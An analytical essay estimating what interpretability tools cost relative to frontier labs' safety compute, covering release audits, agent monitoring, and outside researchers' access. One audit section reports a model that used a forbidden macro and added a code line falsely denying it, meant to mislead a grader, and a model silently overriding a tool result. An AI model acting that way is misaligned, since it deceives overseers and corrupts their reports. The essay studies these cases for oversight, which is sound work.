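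The best source for the safety share of compute is a set of figures Anthropic released in September 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers disclose how they divide their compute, and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own split. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work took about 6% of the compute for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July. AI-driven research and development took about 12%.

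Converting the 6% to dollars requires guessing how much of Anthropic's compute goes to research and development. The third-quarter expense averages about $760 million a week. If research and development took between a quarter and a half of that, safety work got between $11 million and $23 million a week, or roughly $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion a year. This estimate treats the whole expense as compute and one week in July as typical, so it could be off by a factor of two or three.

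There seems to be no public figure for how much of this goes to interpretability, so the next table compares the tools' costs with the whole safety share, using the lower estimate of $11 million a week. The last three rows are for Kimi K2, the trillion-parameter open model, at half of peak speed.

| Tools | Price at $2.95 per H100-hour | Time to spend as much on all safety compute |
|---|---|---|
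| Cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 9B | $11,300 | 10 minutes |
| Suite the size of Gemma Scope | $103,000 | An hour and a half |
| Kimi K2, 915 autoencoders with 131K latents | $136,000 | Two hours |
| Kimi K2, 915 autoencoders with 16.8 million latents | $89 million | Eight weeks |
| Kimi K2, 183 autoencoders with a billion latents | $15 billion | 25 years |

Anthropic could train an ordinary suite of autoencoders for every model it releases at little cost relative to its budget. A suite as wide as OpenAI's GPT-4 autoencoder would use a large part of the company's safety compute for the year. Billion-latent autoencoders at every site would cost more than Anthropic spent on all its compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026.

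Rental prices may understate what a chip-hour is worth inside a company that is short of chips. Sacra reports that Anthropic bought $5 billion of higher-cost short-term compute, and that its third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times its compute and infrastructure expense. If a suite displaced paying customers at that ratio, $103,000 of compute would cost the company about $177,000 in revenue. That is still small for Anthropic, but the 16.8-million-latent suite would cost over $150 million in revenue at the same ratio, and the company would have to justify it against other uses of the compute.

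Safety research can be a high priority even if it gets a low share of compute. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the September measurements, includes Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so the share does not represent the company's total effort. The caveat is reasonable for interpretability, where a linear probe costs cents and a day of a researcher's time costs hundreds of dollars. It also suits Anthropic, because outsiders can't check it without staffing figures.

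Anthropic's legal form also leaves its board to decide how much to spend on safety. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that the company plays down its willingness to pay real costs for safety.

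### OpenAI's 20% and other clues

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the compute the company had secured to date, to be used over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". *Fortune* reported the same month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that the team's compute never came close to 20%.

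Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the promised compute would have shrunk each year as a share of the company's total, because the 20% applied only to chips secured by July 2023. If the company's compute grew tenfold, those chips would make up 2% of the total, and spreading their use over four years would lower the share further. A pledge meant to keep up with frontier models has to be based on current compute.

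OpenAI's total costs in 2025 were $34 billion, with close to half paid to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. These figures come from a leaked financial statement and don't list safety spending separately. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. That estimate combines research, training and serving customers, so it gives little information about how OpenAI divides its compute.

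Google DeepMind hasn't published its interpretability budget either, but it has released its tools. The single-layer tools in Gemma Scope 2 took 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP by the earlier rough estimate for the base models. Renting enough H100s to supply that compute would cost about $265,000. Storing the 110 petabytes of activations on owned disks for three months would cost about the same. Together, these costs may be less than DeepMind pays two senior researchers in a year.

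Author lists give a rough idea of how many people this work takes. *Circuit Tracing*, on cross-layer transcoders, has 27 authors, and the 2026 study that introduced NLAs has 20. Five people are on both lists, so 42 people worked on the two projects, some perhaps only briefly. At an assumed $500,000 per researcher per year, which may be low for a leading developer, 20 researchers cost $10 million a year. That would pay for training almost a hundred suites the size of Gemma Scope.

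Better disclosure could replace much of this guesswork. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log the chip-hours, type of work and model for every computing job, and publish totals by category. Dean and Larsen want to verify a slowdown in capabilities research, and they think robust auditing could limit the error to about 6%. In their hypothetical example, capabilities research takes 66% of a company's compute when there is no slowdown, so an error that size would not hide a large cut. It could easily hide a change in interpretability spending, which is only part of the safety budget. A company could still use the logs to report interpretability separately.

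### What release audits have used

Interpretability tools have their most direct use in the audits that developers carry out before releasing a model. So far, developers have applied the expensive tools to small amounts of text.

In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to investigate why the model sometimes ignored its tools' results. In one conversation, a user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer beforehand and was relying on it instead of the tool's result. An attribution graph supported this explanation, showing that latents for numbers ending in 91 were already active on the original problem.

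Starting with the NLA lowers costs because researchers then need to read attribution graphs only for explanations that look promising. Researchers examined five conversations to study the tendency to answer English prompts in other languages.

The audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, used an NLA to examine a case in which the model used a macro despite instructions not to, and added a line to its code claiming that it hadn't. According to the NLA's descriptions, the model was thinking about whoever would grade the task and meant the line to mislead them. None of this thinking appeared in the model's visible output.

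Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also measured how often Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, using seven alignment evaluations, nine capability evaluations and several sets of ordinary conversations. They ran the NLA on 50 tokens from each transcript and had a language model grade the descriptions. Two researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the language model 97% of the time.

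The computation was probably modest. One set of ordinary conversations had 50 transcripts. If the other 18 sets were the same size, the NLA had to generate about 24 million tokens, which would cost about $600 at $25 per million. Someone also had to design the comparison, write a grader that could distinguish suspicion of being tested from mentions of exam questions, and grade the 186 descriptions. Six hours of this work at $100 an hour would cost as much as the tokens.

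### From audits to monitoring

Anthropic could afford to use NLAs much more widely. 凤凰网 reports that the company's monitoring of its own AI agents flags about 100,000 records a week for further checks, and that about 50 of these go to a person. Using NLAs to read 50 tokens from each flagged record would require generating 2.5 billion tokens a week. At the prices Sacra lists for Anthropic's customers, that would cost $50,000 a week with a model priced like Opus 5.5 and $125,000 with one priced like Fable 5.1. The higher figure is about 1% of the lower estimate for safety compute.

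People could not review all the flags. In the study of Opus 4.6, the NLA and its grader flagged 2 of 50 internal coding transcripts for signs that the model suspected a test. Both turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations. A sample of 50 is too small to give a precise rate, but 4% of 100,000 records a week would be 4,000 flags, 80 times the number that people now review. Language models could check most of them, but how much the NLA added would then depend on how reliable those checks were.

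### Ready before the next model

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and had followed it with Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5 by the end of October, or about one new version every two months. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a cross-layer transcoder has a large initial cost, which can be spread over many prompts. Frequent releases leave less time to trace those prompts. If researchers trace 100 prompts before the model is out of date, the $11,300 cost of a tool like the one for Gemma 2 9B adds $113 to each graph, about as much as an hour of a researcher's time. If they trace only ten, it adds $1,130.

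Adapting tools from the previous model version should save time mainly after small updates. A new pretraining run produces a model with different activations and possibly a different number of layers, so developers have to rebuild the tools from scratch.

Using more chips can make up for starting training late. With 512 H100s, a suite the size of Gemma Scope takes about three days to train, and one for Kimi K2 takes about four. The NLA for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 chips. These times exclude failed runs, the search for good settings and adapting software to a new model, which can take longer than the final run.

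In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* a legal minimum wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers let a much stronger model help build the next one. In 60 days, 128 H100s could supply about 184,000 chip-hours for about $540,000, enough to train five suites the size of Gemma Scope. Developers could therefore train the usual tools comfortably within the wait.

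Human reading would take up much more of the sixty-day audit. Each person would have about 43 working days, or 340 hours. At one to two hours per attribution graph, ten researchers who did nothing else could read between 1,700 and 3,400 graphs. That is plenty for investigating a few dozen suspicious behaviours but very few for checking what a model will do across millions of different tasks, so the auditors would have to rely on automated reading or on other tests to choose the prompts.

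The proposal would not slow every release, since it applies only to much stronger models and depends on legislation. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators but won't slow its development on its own. Meanwhile, Anthropic's own work is speeding up. 凤凰网 reports that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude could also help train interpretability tools and read their output, so automation shortens the time between models but lets researchers do more in that time.

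### What outsiders can afford

A $100,000 grant buys about 34,000 H100-hours. That would pay for one suite almost the size of Gemma Scope, eight cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 9B at the estimated efficiency, or more than 50 NLAs for single layers of Gemma 3 27B. Most university projects need far less, because they study one layer of a small model or use tools that DeepMind or Alibaba has already released.

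Even a group that can afford GPUs may struggle to get them. SemiAnalysis reports that on-demand rentals of every type of GPU sold out in early 2026, and that customers who had chips were unwilling to give them up. A one-year contract is more secure but suits a research group badly, because the group pays for the chips even when it has no work for them at night and between projects. Eight H100s at $2.35 an hour each cost about $165,000 for the year.

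Chips are still available outside the leading AI companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Their share may grow a great deal within a few years, which would leave universities bidding against them for a smaller remainder.

For very large open models, running the model being studied is itself a major expense. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Sacra. Even at half a byte per parameter, it needs the memory of at least 18 H100s. Keeping it loaded would cost about $1,300 a day, not including the cost of training any tools. A group that used it for only a few hours a day would waste most of that money.

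Shared services spread that cost over many users. The National Deep Inference Fabric, which Northeastern University runs with $9 million from the US National Science Foundation, keeps large open models loaded on shared chips. Researchers send it code that reads or changes activations, and it runs the code alongside the model and returns the results. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models it has hosted, take up at least 11 H100s at 2 bytes per number. Renting those chips for a year would cost $284,000, far too much for a group that only wants to run a few hundred prompts.

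The service is less useful for building a suite, because someone still has to store or process the activations from billions of tokens. Neuronpedia instead hosts finished tools. Its free limit for NLAs lets a user read 50 tokens from each of about 38 transcripts an hour, so one person could repeat a test on 50 transcripts in an afternoon without renting a chip.

Both services work with open models. Outsiders can study a private model only with the developer's permission, however large their grant. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors in November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One is Goodfire, whose experience with Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-R1 should help it study large models. Each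 assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

An assessor who can read activations on the developer's own hardware avoids most of the costs a university faces. It might even use the developer's existing tools. But then its conclusions depend partly on tools it did not build, and testing those tools properly takes some of the time and chips it saved.

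### Would more money help?

Leike's complaint is the clearest evidence that a safety team inside a rich company can run short of compute. How much compute researchers request also depends on how much they expect to get. A team that knows it can't have 30 million H100-hours won't plan a suite that needs them, so a small budget may look sufficient only because nobody has proposed anything larger.

One argument that money is not the main limit is that the existing tools are cheap. Google DeepMind could afford sparse autoencoders when it gave them lower priority in 2025, and a larger budget would not have changed the test results behind that decision. Longer training also does not reliably make NLA descriptions more accurate. By OpenAI's formula for GPT-4, increasing a sparse autoencoder from 16.8 million latents to a billion would lower the reconstruction error only slightly. For a model like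 Kimi K2, that increase would take more than 800 times the compute.

There is still a good argument for spending hundreds of millions of dollars on very wide autoencoders if dangerous plans have their own latents and only autoencoders that wide would learn them. If either assumption is in doubt, the money would be better spent on people and on comparisons between methods. The evidence so far favours spending on people and comparisons for developers, who can already train more tools than their staff can test.

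What outside researchers can do with a safety budget depends on the model they study. A university group studying an open model with a few billion parameters can buy or borrow nearly everything it needs. With a trillion-parameter open model, money and engineering skill become serious obstacles, and shared services only partly help. With a private model, the first obstacle is access, since an extra $100,000 is of little use to an evaluator who can't see the model's activations.
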